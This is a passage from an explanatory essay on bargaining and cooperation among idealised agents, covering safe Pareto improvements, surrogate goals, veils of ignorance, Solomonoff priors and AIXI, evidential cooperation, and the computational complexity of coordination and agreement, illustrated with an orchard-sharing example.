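Critch argues that agents who can't communicate should reach agreements through arguments like this one, because these take much less computation than nested simulations. He seems to be right in this example, since six lines replace an average of 100 runs. But he doesn't compare the computation required in general, and finding an argument can be much harder than checking one. A program can check a written proof in polynomial time, whereas deciding whether a statement has any proof below a given length is NP-hard. The saving is most reliable when the parties already know what kind of argument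 to look for, or can attach a proof to their code. A commenter also objected that without simulation, an agent could cooperate only with parties it could prove enough about.

Program equilibrium works well when the parties agree on the outcome they want, but Chicken is harder because they disagree. Ada could submit a program that gives her 7 crates and punishes any program that refuses, and Ben could submit one that does the same for him. If they submit these programs without seeing each other's, both programs carry out the punishment. Conitzer and Oesterheld call this a problem of *equilibrium selection*. They also report experiments in which standard learning algorithms settled on mutual defection even in games where the programs could have cooperated.

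Disarmament is a more gradual approach, in which the parties take turns giving up options and verify each step before taking the next. It doesn't always lead to a good outcome, and determining whether it can is NP-hard in general.

### Safe Pareto improvements

Ada and Ben may never agree on who should yield, but they could still agree to make a deadlock less harmful. *Safe Pareto improvements for delegated game playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2022) considers players who send representatives to play a game for them. The players trust their representatives' skill but can't predict how they will play. The players can jointly tell the representatives to use only some of the available moves and to score the outcomes differently. A *safe Pareto improvement* is a set of such instructions that leaves every player at least as well off as they would have been without them, however the representatives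 would have played.

Suppose Ada and Ben send representatives to negotiate using the table above. By default, if both representatives insist, Ada and Ben farm separately and get 2 crates each. They agree that if this happens, they will pool their land anyway and take 4 crates each. They also instruct their representatives to negotiate as though a deadlock would still leave each of them with only 2 crates.

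| What the representatives do | Result before (Ada, Ben) | Score the representatives use | Result after (Ada, Ben) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both yield | 6, 6 | 6, 6 | 6, 6 |
| Ada's insists, Ben's yields | 7, 3 | 7, 3 | 7, 3 |
| Ada's yields, Ben's insists | 3, 7 | 3, 7 | 3, 7 |
| Both insist | 2, 2 | 2, 2 | 4, 4 |

The representatives use the same numbers as before, so they have no reason to play differently. Ada and Ben get the same result as before if anyone yields, and a better one if nobody does. They don't have to agree on a fair division or estimate how likely a deadlock is.

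The false score is essential. If the representatives knew that a deadlock gave each side 4 crates, each would do better by insisting whatever the other did, getting 7 crates instead of 6 if the other didn't insist and 4 instead of 3 if it did. Both would insist every time, even if they would otherwise have agreed on 6 crates each.

The guarantee depends on the assumption that the representatives play two games with the same structure in the same way. Oesterheld and Conitzer also assume that removing a move that is always worse than another makes no difference. These assumptions are much weaker than assuming that the representatives will reach any particular equilibrium.

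One application is a *surrogate goal*. Suppose Bob threatens to smash Alice's hot-dog cart. Alice could hire a manager who hates purple carts slightly more than smashed ones, and who is as willing to pay to prevent the painting as Alice would be to prevent the smashing. If painting the cart costs Bob no more than smashing it, he does better by threatening to paint it. If he carries out that threat, Alice has a purple cart that still works.

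Another is a simulated fight, in which the parties agree to honour the result of a mock war instead of fighting a real one. The Center on Long-Term Risk cites single combat between champions as a historical precedent, though it says the comparison has important limits.

### Whether each party would agree

A safe improvement makes everyone better off if everyone adopts it, but Ben may still suspect that Ada will exploit his willingness to take part. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) studies players who have probabilistic beliefs about each other and submit programs that can *renegotiate*. Such a program first makes its usual demand. If the demands are incompatible and the other program can also renegotiate, both propose outcomes that are better for everyone than the fight, and they adopt one if their proposals match.

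In the Center's example, one party demands half of the control over a new AI system, while the other demands 80% and will set off a doomsday device if refused. With renegotiation, both keep their demands, but if talks fail, they fight for control without the device.

DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that under certain assumptions about the players' beliefs, each player prefers a program that can renegotiate. They also prove that each is willing to renegotiate at least until everyone gets as much as they would in their worst Pareto-optimal outcome. In the orchard table, this is 3 crates each, so a deadlock would leave Ada and Ben no worse off than yielding would have.

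This bound follows from an offer that each side can make. If both insist, Ada offers to accept any improvement that gives Ben at most 3 crates. He would have got 3 by yielding, so her offer gives him no reason to insist in the hope of a better fallback. Ben makes the same offer to her. The best outcome that satisfies both offers is 3 crates each, and they can find it without agreeing on what is fair.

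DiGiovanni and colleagues also prove that renegotiation guarantees nothing better than this bound, which can be very low. If Ada and Ben could also demand 7⅓ crates, the worst Pareto-optimal outcome for each would be 2 crates, so renegotiation would guarantee them no more than farming alone. The guarantee is most valuable when a fight would be much worse than surrender, as with the doomsday device.

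Oesterheld and Conitzer show that finding a safe improvement is also computationally hard under specific assumptions about how the representatives play, partly because the players may have to find a new game with the same structure as the old one. This resembles looking for a copy of one network inside another, which is NP-hard. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2025) treats the assumptions as constraints that link the outcomes of different games. Checking whether arbitrary constraints of this kind guarantee an improvement is co-NP-complete, as hard as confirming that a large logic puzzle has no solution.

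*Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) considers promises that an observer can check after the game, so the parties don't need to inspect each other's code. In one version, the players agree which real outcome will follow from each result of a "token game" that has no stakes of its own, and then play the token game. Observers can check whether the players kept the agreement without knowing how anyone reasoned.

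In its agenda, the Center on Long-Term Risk says that safe improvements will probably be used by default, but that this isn't certain enough to rely on. One unsolved problem is how to choose between safe improvements. Ada might propose that a deadlock should give her 7 crates and Ben 3, while Ben proposes the reverse. Both proposals improve on 2 crates each, so Ada and Ben are back in their original dispute. The renegotiation bound solves only part of this problem.

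DiGiovanni and colleagues' results also assume that the parties commit independently, without trying to influence each other by going first. The Center reports unpublished work suggesting that the core argument holds without this assumption, but says it still needs to check this. The results also assume that Ada doesn't expect Ben to bargain harder against her because she is willing to renegotiate. He might if he judged her by a crude signal, such as whether she uses safe improvements at all. Finally, each party must be able to verify what the other *would* have demanded if it had refused to take part, which may be much harder than verifying what it does demand.

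It is also unclear what a party has to hold constant. Suppose Ada demands 60% of something whether or not Ben takes part in a safe improvement. Ben then seems to have no reason to refuse. But if Ada had known in advance that he would refuse, she might have demanded only 50%, because a deadlock would have been more dangerous. Her general expectation that deadlocks will do little harm has already raised her demand. The Center hasn't settled whether this should count against her.

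The order of commitments may matter too. If Alice first hires the manager who hates purple paint and then lets him decide how firmly to resist threats, he has a reason not to provoke them, because he would hate the result if Bob carried them out. If Alice instead commits to resisting threats before she hires him, she may commit too firmly, because she expects the threats to be harmless to her by the time they arrive. Some researchers therefore think that surrogate goals work only if a party adopts them before making any other bargaining commitments. The Center worries that developers could rule out surrogate goals by accident, for example by forbidding an AI system to change its goals without human approval, with no exception for a war that leaves nobody to give it.

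## The veil of ignorance and the shared prior

Ngo's fourth proposal also holds each agent to the commitments it would have made before it knew who it was or what it valued. In Ada and Ben's contest over 7 crates, someone with an even chance of being either grower expects 6 crates if both yield, 5 if only one insists, and 2 if both insist. Such a person would not commit to insisting. The third proposal couldn't produce this result, because even an earlier Ada who had barely begun to think still favored Ada.

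The rule protects Ada only if Ben follows it too. If she yields because of a promise she would have made behind the veil, and he ignores his, she gets 3 crates and he gets 7. So each agent needs some reason to expect the others to choose from behind the same veil.

### Harsanyi's veil and Rawls's

Harsanyi used the veil of ignorance in the 1950s, alongside his aggregation theorem. Someone comparing two societies imagines having an equal chance of being each member, with that member's circumstances and tastes, and picks the society with the higher expected utility. For a merged agent, this gives a weighted sum of the parties' utilities in which each party's weight is the chance of being that party, so nobody has to bargain over the weights. In the greenhouse example, equal chances give Ada 5 units and Ben 7.5.

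In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the philosopher John Rawls also had people choose principles without knowing their place in society, their talents or their idea of a good life. But he denied that they had any basis for assigning probabilities to who they would be, and he thought the stakes were too high to guess. He concluded that they should choose the arrangement that is best for whoever ends up worst off. If Ada's and Ben's units are comparable, this rule gives each of them 6.18. Harsanyi objected that such a rule ignores how unlikely the worst case may be, and that someone who lived by it could never board a plane to take a better job.

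Ngo's proposal requires Harsanyi's version, because whether a promise is worth making behind the veil depends on how likely an agent is to be the party that benefits. Ngo's next worry is which prior to use for these probabilities. Rawls's rule would also give odd results if the veil covered every possible agent, because the worst-off agent might be impossible to satisfy, and everyone else would have to serve it.

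Ngo's agents have to decide what to want without knowing their own values, and Rawls has an answer to this problem. The people behind his veil want "primary goods", such as liberties, income and opportunities, which are useful for almost any plan of life. Paperclip and staple makers could similarly agree that they both want steel, but an agent that wants the universe left untouched has no use for it.

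Harsanyi's version has a different problem, which is that averaging the prospect of being Ada with the prospect of being Ben requires a common scale for their utilities. Harsanyi thought people could find one because their tastes all arise from the same basic psychology, but agents built on different principles may not share a basic psychology.

### Whether the race comes back

Soto replied to Ngo's list with two objections to the fourth proposal. The first has five premises:

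1. Several veils may stand out equally. Soto supposes there are five, and sees no reason why there should be exactly one.
2. If all the agents accepted the same veil, they would avoid disastrous conflicts.
3. Each veil leads to a different outcome, so under the third, for example, one agent might do slightly better and another slightly worse.
4. An agent that expects the others to give in gains by committing early to the third veil and refusing the rest.
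5. Nothing rules out agents with that expectation, though Soto thinks they are somewhat less likely than agents with more ordinary beliefs.

The agents then race again, this time to choose the veil. Suppose Ada paid for two thirds of the greenhouse. One natural veil gives an equal chance of being Ada or Ben. Another makes the chance of being each person proportional to the money they contributed, so being Ada is twice as likely as being Ben. Under the first, Ada gets 5 units and Ben gets 7.5. Under the second, the best policy gives Ada all 10 units and Ben nothing. If each commits to accepting only the veil that gives them more, they make no deal and both get nothing.

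The same two veils would cause no trouble in the first orchard, because both lead to 6 crates each. Ada and Ben could disagree about the veil and still agree about the harvest. This fits Soto's conclusion that the race has no general theoretical solution, and that we have to look at which agents exist and what they believe.

Ngo asked Soto to explain this objection but doesn't seem to have replied to the explanation. Ngo's fifth proposal partly answers the objection, since it admits only a prior that is clearly not cherry-picked. That would exclude a veil that Ada had invented to suit herself, but it wouldn't settle the greenhouse dispute, where each side can give a respectable reason for its choice.

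Soto's second objection applies even if there is only one veil. Behind it, you might turn out to be powerful or weak. If some powerful agents have strange enough utilities, a policy of demanding aggressively when powerful is a good bet. Soto's example is an agent whose utility is exponential in the number of paperclips. Similarly, suppose Ada's utility doubles with every crate, while Ben's is still one point per crate.

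| Outcome | Ada's score | Ben's score | Expected score behind the veil |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both yield | 64 | 6 | 35 |
| Ada insists, Ben yields | 128 | 3 | 65.5 |
| Ada yields, Ben insists | 8 | 7 | 7.5 |
| Both insist | 4 | 2 | 3 |

The best policy is now for Ada to insist and Ben to yield. Even if there is a 48% chance that Ben will fight, it is better for Ada to insist than for both to yield.

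Ngo replied that if the gains to the powerful outweigh the losses to the weak, this seems optimal. Soto disagreed. He cares about happy people, and his utility is at most proportional to their number, so he doesn't think it would be best to turn all his resources into paperclips for someone with more extreme preferences. He allowed that a preference utilitarian, who wants to satisfy everyone's preferences whatever they are, might accept that outcome.

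Ngo is right by the standard of the veil, since someone who might be either party would choose this policy. But Soto asks why an agent that has values should adopt that standard. An agent was supposed to accept the veil because it gains if others accept it too. An agent that expects to hand over everything and receive nothing has no such reason, so Ngo needs either a further argument for obeying the veil or a guarantee that nobody does worse than at the disagreement point.

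The aggressive result also depends on the scale. If we rescale both utility functions so that separate farming scores 0 and 7 crates scores 1, the expected score behind the veil is 0.64 when both yield and 0.60 when only Ada insists. The veil then favours peace, although neither grower's preferences have changed. We can't say how common Soto's problem would be without first choosing a scale, and the veil doesn't provide one.

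### A prior that stands out

Ngo objected that agents behind a single veil would have nothing left to base a prior on. In his fifth proposal, he answers this objection with a *Schelling prior*.

The name comes from the economist Thomas Schelling, who in 1960 described asking people where and when they would try to meet someone in New York if they couldn't communicate. Many chose the information booth at Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon. The booth's only advantage over other meeting places is that people expect each other to think of it. Choices like this are now called *Schelling points* or *focal points*. A Schelling prior would be a focal point among probability distributions, and Ngo wants the one that most helps cooperation "across the multiverse".

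A commenter couldn't see how this answered the objection. The answer seems to replace the question of what an agent should believe behind the veil with the question of which beliefs it would be useful for others to expect the agent to act on. That may be a reasonable change, because an agent that has set aside all its evidence can't check whether one prior is more accurate than another. But to work out which prior helps cooperation most, an agent has to estimate which other agents exist and how they would respond, which itself requires a prior. It can avoid this circularity only if the right prior is obvious without the calculation, as noon was to Schelling's respondents.

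Ngo doesn't name a particular prior. The leading candidate is the one Ray Solomonoff proposed in the 1960s, which favours whatever a short computer program can produce. To define it, choose a *universal machine*, meaning a computer that can run any program, and feed it random bits from a fair coin. The *Solomonoff prior* of a series of observations x is the probability that the machine's output begins with x:

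M(x) = the sum of 2^(−length of p) over the programs p whose output begins with x.

To avoid double counting, the sum includes only programs that need their last bit to produce x. A 20-bit program contributes about one millionth. A series of a thousand zeros might have a program that short, but most series of a thousand coin tosses have no program much shorter than the series, so each has a prior of roughly 2^(−1000).

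This prior is arguably natural. It gives a positive probability to every pattern that a program could generate, and it makes simple patterns more probable than complicated ones. A predictor that uses it also learns quickly. *On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) cites a result that compares this predictor with one that already knows the true probabilities. If a computable process generates the data and the informed predictor makes E errors, the predictor using Solomonoff's prior makes at most E errors plus a term that grows with the square root of E.

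But every universal machine gives a different prior. One machine can imitate another if it first reads a translation program, so switching machines changes a series' probability by at most a fixed factor. If the translation program is 100 bits long, that factor could be about 10³⁰. For example, one could build a universal machine that prints the complete works of Shakespeare if its first bit is 0 and otherwise runs the remaining bits as an ordinary program, which would give the works of Shakespeare a prior of at least one half.

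The usual defence is that the choice of machine stops mattering once enough data has arrived. This works for a scientist, but agents behind a veil of ignorance have observed nothing. They might agree to use the simplest universal machine, but they would need a way to measure the simplicity of machines, and different measures will favour different machines. Soto's first objection to veils therefore applies to machines too. No agent would accept an obviously rigged machine, but there may be many machines that aren't rigged.

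### How closely a computer can approach it

Ngo also wanted a prior that a wide range of agents could easily reason about, but *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) points out that none of the infinitely many Solomonoff priors is computable. Suppose you want the prior of a series x. You could run every possible program in parallel and, each time one prints x, add its contribution to a total. The total rises towards the right answer and never exceeds it. But some programs will run for a very long time before they print x and others will never print it. No general method can tell which are which, so you never know how much is still missing from the total.

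A quantity is *lower semicomputable* if a program can approach it steadily from below in this way. It is *limit computable*, a weaker property, if some program produces estimates that converge on it, though they may move away from it for a while. In both cases you can stop the program at any time and read off an estimate, but you won't know how good it is.

Predicting the next observation is harder than estimating the prior of a fixed series. The probability that the next bit after x is 1 is M(x1)/M(x), and a ratio of two rising estimates can go up or down. These predictions are limit computable but not lower semicomputable. Some programs stop producing output, so the probabilities of the possible next bits sum to less than 1. Solomonoff's normalised prior rescales these probabilities, and it is also limit computable but not lower semicomputable. Leike and Hutter report that a prior that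 leaves out those programs altogether is not even limit computable, at least for some universal machines.

*AIXI*, which Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000, is an ideal agent that uses a version of Solomonoff's prior covering every environment that a program can approximate from below. It considers every possible series of future actions and observations and chooses the action with the highest expected total reward, usually with later rewards discounted.

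Leike and Hutter argue that an ideal agent should be limit computable, because otherwise nobody could approximate it with an ordinary computer and it would be useless as a guide to research. They prove that AIXI, as Hutter originally defined it for an endless future, fails this test. There are two reasons:

- Two actions may have exactly equal value. It doesn't matter which of them AIXI takes, but a program that only has improving estimates can't tell an exact tie from a very small difference, and may switch between the actions forever.
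- The original definition calculates an action's value on the assumption that the environment will go on producing observations forever. Determining which environments will do so is harder than any limit-computable task.

The agent avoids the first problem if it accepts any action whose value is within a small margin ε of the best. It avoids the second if the value of each step is defined in terms of the next, without assuming that the future is endless. With both changes, Leike and Hutter obtain a version of AIXI that is limit computable. This version is still uncomputable, so its designers can't be sure that the action it currently favours is within the margin. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) later adds an agent that explores more than AIXI. This agent is also limit computable, and its performance, averaged over time, is guaranteed to be nearly optimal in the long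 run.

All of this concerns an agent whose observations depend only on what it has actually done, so Omega's games fall outside the model.

Practical approximations change the prior. *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) describes several, the most powerful of which was then MC-AIXI-CTW. It replaces the set of all programs with a much smaller family of models that predict the next observation from the last few, and it estimates the value of actions from randomly simulated futures. Brute force is enough for repeated games with two players and two moves each, such as the prisoner's dilemma. For a single agent, the loss from such shortcuts may be acceptable. Agents that want a *shared* prior must also agree on the shortcuts, and there are far more reasonable shortcuts than reasonable ideals. Different approximations to Solomonoff's prior also needn't converge on the same predictions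 as data accumulates, so the usual defence of the choice of machine doesn't apply to them.

### Picking the same compromise without communicating

The best-developed model of agents that must choose a compromise independently comes from work on *evidential cooperation in large worlds*. *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (Oesterheld, 2017) starts from Douglas Hofstadter's argument that you should cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma against someone who reasons just as you do, because your choice is evidence about theirs. If the universe is large enough, it probably contains many civilisations that reason as we do but have different values. Helping to promote their values here gives us evidence that they are promoting ours elsewhere.

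This requires less of the agents than the program games did. They don't have to read each other's code, simulate each other or check afterwards who kept the bargain. They don't even have to help the same agents that help them. One civilisation might benefit a second, the second a third, and the third the first.

The agents do have to settle on the same compromise. Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, treats this as a bargaining problem, although the players never negotiate. Each player is a universe with one civilisation and has a *type*, which covers its values and abilities. The players share a prior over types, and each updates on its own type. They therefore know their own values when they judge a compromise, so none of them is behind a veil of ignorance. This avoids Ngo's problem of how to choose without values, but the shared prior remains an assumption.

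For most of the results, Treutlein assumes that a player's utility is a sum of separate contributions from each universe. If the available trade-offs vary smoothly, the players reach a Pareto-optimal outcome only if they all maximise the same weighted sum of utilities. Suppose one player would give up 2 points of paperclip value for 1 of staple value, while another would do the reverse. The first could produce slightly more paperclips and the second slightly more staples, which would increase the total of both.

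One way to choose the weights is to rescale every utility function to have the same variance across the possible outcomes, then add them up. Treutlein rejects this because some players may lose by taking part. In one example, the first player can give up 1 point to give the second player 3, and the second can do nothing in return. Their utilities already have equal variance, so the rule requires the first player to make the sacrifice. A player that foresees this will decline to join. Soto made a similar complaint about the paperclip maker. Treutlein's solution is to require that a compromise leave nobody worse off than the disagreement point.

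The Nash solution meets this requirement, and Treutlein thinks it could be a Schelling point. It follows from a few plausible axioms. Economists have also derived it from models of how people haggle, such as one in which two sides take turns making offers and each refusal carries a small chance that talks will break down. It is simple enough that other civilisations would probably discover it early. In Google Scholar searches, Treutlein consistently found over ten times as many papers on it as on the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, but acknowledges that this may partly be because Nash is famous and his solution came first.

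Treutlein also gives an example in which the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution treats players with shared values badly. Three players have to divide a gain of 1 point, and two of them have the same utility function, so whatever one gets, the other gets too. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives half a point to their shared cause and half to the third player. The Nash solution gives two thirds to the shared cause, which is what the two would have received in total if they had wanted different things. But then it matters how many players hold each set of values, and the players would have to work that out from the prior.

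These arguments concern which solution would come to mind. Treutlein also looks for support in the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn's *dependency equilibria*. In these equilibria, the players' choices may be correlated, and each player does as well as possible given what its own choice indicates about the others. The Nash solution qualifies, at least when the disagreement point is what the players would do without cooperating. But so does every other arrangement that all the players prefer to not cooperating, so the concept can't be used to select one compromise. The argument that similar minds will find the same axioms is, as Treutlein describes it, a judgement of psychological plausibility.

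Even if everyone picks the same compromise, the gains may be small. Suppose there are two types, every universe has the same resources, and the value of resources spent on either type's goals grows with their square root. Each type assigns probability q to any other universe being of the other type. If each spends a share s of its resources on the other's goals, and there are so many universes that its own hardly matters, its expected utility is proportional to (1 − q)√(1 − s) + q√s. The best choice of s gives these results:

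| Probability of the other type (q) | Share spent on the other type's goals (s) | Gain over not cooperating |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 41% |
| 25% | 10% | 5.4% |
| 10% | 1.2% | 0.6% |

When q is small, each type expects few partners and expects each to give little, so the gain falls roughly with the square of q. Treutlein finds that the gain falls more slowly if the value of resources grows with their logarithm. The gain depends on what each type believes after learning its own values. If both types think that most civilisations resemble themselves, they have less to trade, even though they started from the same prior.

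The disagreement point is another unsolved problem. Nobody makes an offer in this model, so it isn't clear what would count as a failure to agree. One option is to assume that each player would pursue its own goals. Another is to let players choose threats, as Nash did in 1953, but this can leave a player with less than it would get if everyone pursued their own goals. Treutlein doubts that threats should matter among agents that never communicate, but doesn't rule it out.

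Some players may also prefer to cooperate in a smaller group. In one of Treutlein's examples, three players each get 3 points without cooperation. The Nash solution gives the first two 4.33 each and the third 5.67, but the first two could leave the third out and get 5 each. An outcome that gives them 5 each and the third player 3 is stable, meaning that no group could do better on its own. A stable outcome always exists if utilities add up across universes and players outside a group might respond with any compromise that is Pareto-optimal for some group they could form.

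But in another example, no stable outcome gives everyone at least what they would have without cooperation. Two players get 5 points each by pursuing their separate goals, and a third gets 15, mostly as a side effect. The first two can get 8 each by cooperating, which leaves the third with at most 5. They have no reason to heed the third player's objection, even though it is reasonable. Treutlein suggests a lower disagreement point, equal to the best each player could secure if the others made whichever of these compromises was worst for that player. With this change, the Nash solution is guaranteed to be stable only if the new disagreement point is stable, or if no group can gain by splitting off from the solution.

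Treutlein makes several other simplifying assumptions, including a finite number of agents, and says that dropping the shared prior is an important task for future work. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Overview* of the subject lists research from 2017 onwards and says that evidential cooperation is not currently one of the center's priorities.

The model also assumes that each player's beliefs about the others are fixed before the player chooses. Treutlein doubts that forming these beliefs can be fully separated from choosing. To work out what its choice implies about a similar agent, a player has to consider how that agent is reasoning about the player's own choice. A commitment to respond in a certain way could change the answer, so the commitment race could return here too.

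## What the claim of intractability establishes

Ngo gives no proof that his fifth version is "totally computationally intractable", but the argument behind the remark is probably something like this:

1. To act exactly as the ideal merged agent would, an agent must solve every component problem: the bargain, the shifting weights, the choice of a whole policy, the earlier commitments, the veil and the shared prior.
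2. Some of these problems are intractable, and finding the shared prior may be uncomputable.
3. Every real agent has limited time and memory.
4. So no real agent can act exactly as the ideal merged agent would.

Premise 1 is too strong, because an agent can sometimes act correctly without solving every component. In the first orchard, any weights between 3 to 1 and 1 to 3 lead to 6 crates each, so the manager doesn't need to know which of those weights the parties agreed on. The ingredients also overlap. If the parties adopt one prior, their weights never shift, and if the veil fixes the chance of being each party, they have no weights to bargain over. The fifth version then only requires finding the policy with the highest expected utility for someone who could be any of the parties.

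Planning for a merged agent is still at least as hard as ordinary planning. If all the parties want the same thing and none of them is predicting another, the merged agent is a single agent with partial information, whose planning problem is PSPACE-complete. A method that works for every merger must also work for this one, so the argument still holds with a weaker first premise.

Premise 2 is true of the components that have a formal definition, but the hardness results behind it concern the worst case. Premise 3 is obviously true, but together the two premises prove less than they seem to, because hardness results describe how the work grows as cases get larger, and an agent with limited time may only ever meet small cases. The argument therefore supports only the narrower conclusion that no real agent can match the ideal in every case of every size, and even this assumes that problems such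 as the PSPACE-complete ones are as hard as most computer scientists believe. A real agent might still match the ideal in the cases that matter, or come close to it.

To prove more than this, Ngo would have to define a case of the problem, including which other agents exist and how they make their predictions. He would also have to say whether a solution is a whole policy or only the next action, how far it may fall short of the best, and how to measure the size of a case. The measure of size alone can change whether the problem counts as easy. For example, planning for an agent with perfect recall is easy relative to the size of the full game tree but not, as far as anyone knows, relative to the size of a short description of the game.

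### Four different complaints

People who call an ideal intractable may have any of these complaints in mind:

- **It isn't fully defined.** There is no correct answer to compute yet.
- **It is uncomputable.** There is a correct answer, but no program always finds it.
- **It is hard in the worst case.** Some program always finds the answer, but every such program takes unreasonably long on some cases.
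- **It is too slow in typical cases.** Known methods take unreasonably long on the cases that agents actually meet.

More computing power helps with the last two, though not much in the worst case. It doesn't help when the ideal is undefined.

| Ingredient | Most basic complaint | Details |
|---|---|---|
| Bargained weights | Hard in the worst case | Easy for convex bargains with a short description, but the Nash solution can be NP-hard to find when goods are indivisible |
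| Shifting weights | Hard in the worst case | PSPACE-complete with a fixed end date, undecidable without one |
| Updateless response to observations | Hard in the worst case | Easy if no predictor links the agent's answers to different observations, NP-hard or worse if one does |
| Commitments of logically earlier selves | Not fully defined | No satisfactory account of what an earlier self believes about mathematics |
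| Veil of ignorance | Not fully defined | No agreed chance of being each party and no common scale for their utilities |
| Shared prior | Not fully defined | The leading candidate, Solomonoff's prior, depends on the choice of machine and is uncomputable |

"Intractable" fairly describes the first three ingredients. It understates the problem with Solomonoff's prior, and it is premature for the earlier commitments and the veil. Whether the whole ideal is too slow to compute in typical cases is unknown, because nobody has described a typical merger of this kind. The closest evidence is Tewolde and colleagues' tests on forgetful agents, where one local method converged in most of the problems.

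### Separated agents with a common goal

Suppose Ada and Ben's manager runs each plot through a separate branch, and the branches can't talk during the season. They share a goal, but each must act only on what it has seen itself. The standard model of such a team is a *decentralised POMDP*. Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman proved in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (2000) that deciding whether a team of two or more can reach a given expected score is NEXP-complete, provided the number of steps is smaller than the number of states. The problem therefore has no polynomial-time method, and exact methods probably need doubly exponential time in the worst case. A 2002 version of the paper, by Bernstein, Givan and colleagues, showed that the problem is NEXP-hard even for two agents whose combined observations would reveal the exact state of the world.

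The 2000 proof converts a tiling puzzle into a planning problem. The puzzle is to decide whether tiles from a given set can fill a square grid so that all neighbouring tiles match and a particular tile is in the top left corner. In the planning problem, two squares are chosen at random, and each agent sees one of them and names a tile for it. The agents lose a point if they name different tiles for the same square, mismatched tiles for neighbouring squares, or the wrong tile for the corner. They can be sure of losing nothing only if they both follow the same complete and correct tiling. The planning problem has a short description because the squares are chosen one binary digit at a time. For a grid with about a million squares on each side, 80 coin tosses are enough to choose both squares, but the tiling has to cover about a trillion squares.

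A single updateless agent can face the same puzzle. Omega shows it one square, predicts which tile it would have named for the other square, and applies the same penalties. Some policy avoids every penalty if and only if a correct tiling exists, so choosing a whole policy is NEXP-hard when the input is a short description of Omega's rule. This is stronger than the max-cut result, which assumed that Omega published every pair of numbers and implies intractability only if P ≠ NP. The tiling result comes close to proving Ngo's remark for one ingredient, although few predictors are likely to pose problems this hard.

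The extra difficulty of planning for a team comes from the separation between its members. *The Communicative Multiagent Team Decision Problem* (Pynadath and Tambe, 2002) shows that if communication is free, the problem becomes PSPACE-complete, as it is for one agent, because the team loses nothing by sharing every observation. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) treats separation as a difficulty beyond partial information, because the lack of shared beliefs raises planning from PSPACE to NEXP. An ordinary merged agent sees everything the parties see, so it faces only the difficulty of partial information.

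Communication that isn't free may not make the problem easier. Goldman and Zilberstein, in *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems*, found that adding communication left the worst-case complexity unchanged in every class of problem they studied, presumably because the agents then have to plan what to say as well as what to do. Settling for an approximate answer doesn't always help either, since *The Complexity of Multiagent Systems* (2003) gives lower bounds on the complexity of coordination that also hold for approximations.

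Some separated teams are much easier to plan for. Goldman and Zilberstein give polynomial-time methods for two useful classes of problem in which the agents work towards specific goals. If each agent fully observes its own surroundings and the agents affect one another only through a shared reward, the problem's complexity falls from NEXP to NP.

In Treutlein's model, utilities add up across universes. Once paperclip and staple makers in different universes have settled on the same weights, each can maximise the weighted sum in its own universe without knowing what the others are doing. So planning is no harder for them even though they can't communicate.

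### The cost of reaching agreement

Critch's parties should share their evidence before they bet, and Ngo's fifth version also requires them to share a prior. Aumann's theorem implies that honest parties with a common prior can't knowingly keep disagreeing, but it doesn't limit how long they must talk before they agree.

Aaronson, in *The Complexity of Agreement* (2005), supplied a limit. Suppose two parties with a common prior want to estimate a quantity between 0 and 1, such as the chance of a wet summer. They take turns announcing their current estimates, and each updates on what the other says. They count as agreeing if their estimates differ by at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ, where their shared prior determines the probability. Aaronson proved that this takes at most

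1/(δε²) messages.

Ada and Ben need at most 1,000 messages to agree within 0.1 with 90% probability, whether each knows ten relevant facts or ten billion.

The proof tracks the average, over the shared prior, of the square of the latest estimate. Until the parties agree, each message has a probability of at least δ of producing an estimate more than ε away from the last one, which raises this average by more than δε². The average can't exceed 1, so the parties can exchange at most 1/(δε²) messages before they agree. For N parties who can talk only to their neighbours in a network, Aaronson's bound is on the order of Nd²/(δε²), where d is the largest number of links separating any two parties.

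The parties may agree on something false, since the bound concerns only their agreement with each other. It also limits only the number of messages, not the computation needed to produce them. If a state of the world takes 10,000 bits to describe, a perfect reasoner has to handle 2^10,000 possible states. Aaronson therefore considers parties with limited computing power who can calculate the quantity for any given state and draw random samples from the states either party would consider possible. If the right message depends on whether an estimate is above some threshold, these parties may need exponentially many samples to tell which side a very close estimate falls on. Aaronson solves this by having everyone, including perfect reasoners, add random noise to their messages, which hides small errors.

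With this change, the number of samples and calculations doesn't depend on how much the parties know, but it grows exponentially with 1/(δ³ε⁶). For Ada and Ben's values of 0.1 and 90%, 1/(δ³ε⁶) is a billion. Aaronson concedes that the procedure isn't practical, though he expects considerable improvements.

Other work shows that Aaronson's result depends heavily on its assumption about sampling. *Tractable Agreement Protocols* (2024) describes the result as a reduction, in which agreeing is feasible if computing and sampling from the correct probabilities is feasible. Those tasks can themselves be hard. *Bayesian Decision Making in Groups is Hard* (Hazła, Jadbabaie and colleagues, 2017) studies people in a network who repeatedly see their neighbours' choices and update on them. Working out what such a person should believe is NP-hard, even if the correct belief must be either near certainty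 of one state of the world or near certainty of another. It takes polynomial time if the network is transitive, meaning that everyone can also see the people their neighbours see. *Reasoning in Bayesian Opinion Exchange Networks Is PSPACE-Hard* (2018) proves that, in a related model, computing the correct opinion or even approximating it in any meaningful way is PSPACE-hard.

Nayebi (2026), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, extends Aaronson's approach to N agents and M objectives. His subject is agreement between people and AI systems, but the theorems apply to any agents. Each objective scores D possible states between 0 and 1, and the agents must agree on the expected score for every objective. They needn't start with a common prior. Nayebi proves that in the worst case, any method of communicating requires at least a constant times

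MN² log(1/ε) bits,

even for agents with unlimited computing power. He also gives a method that succeeds after at most a constant times

MN²D + M³N⁷/(ε²δ²) messages.

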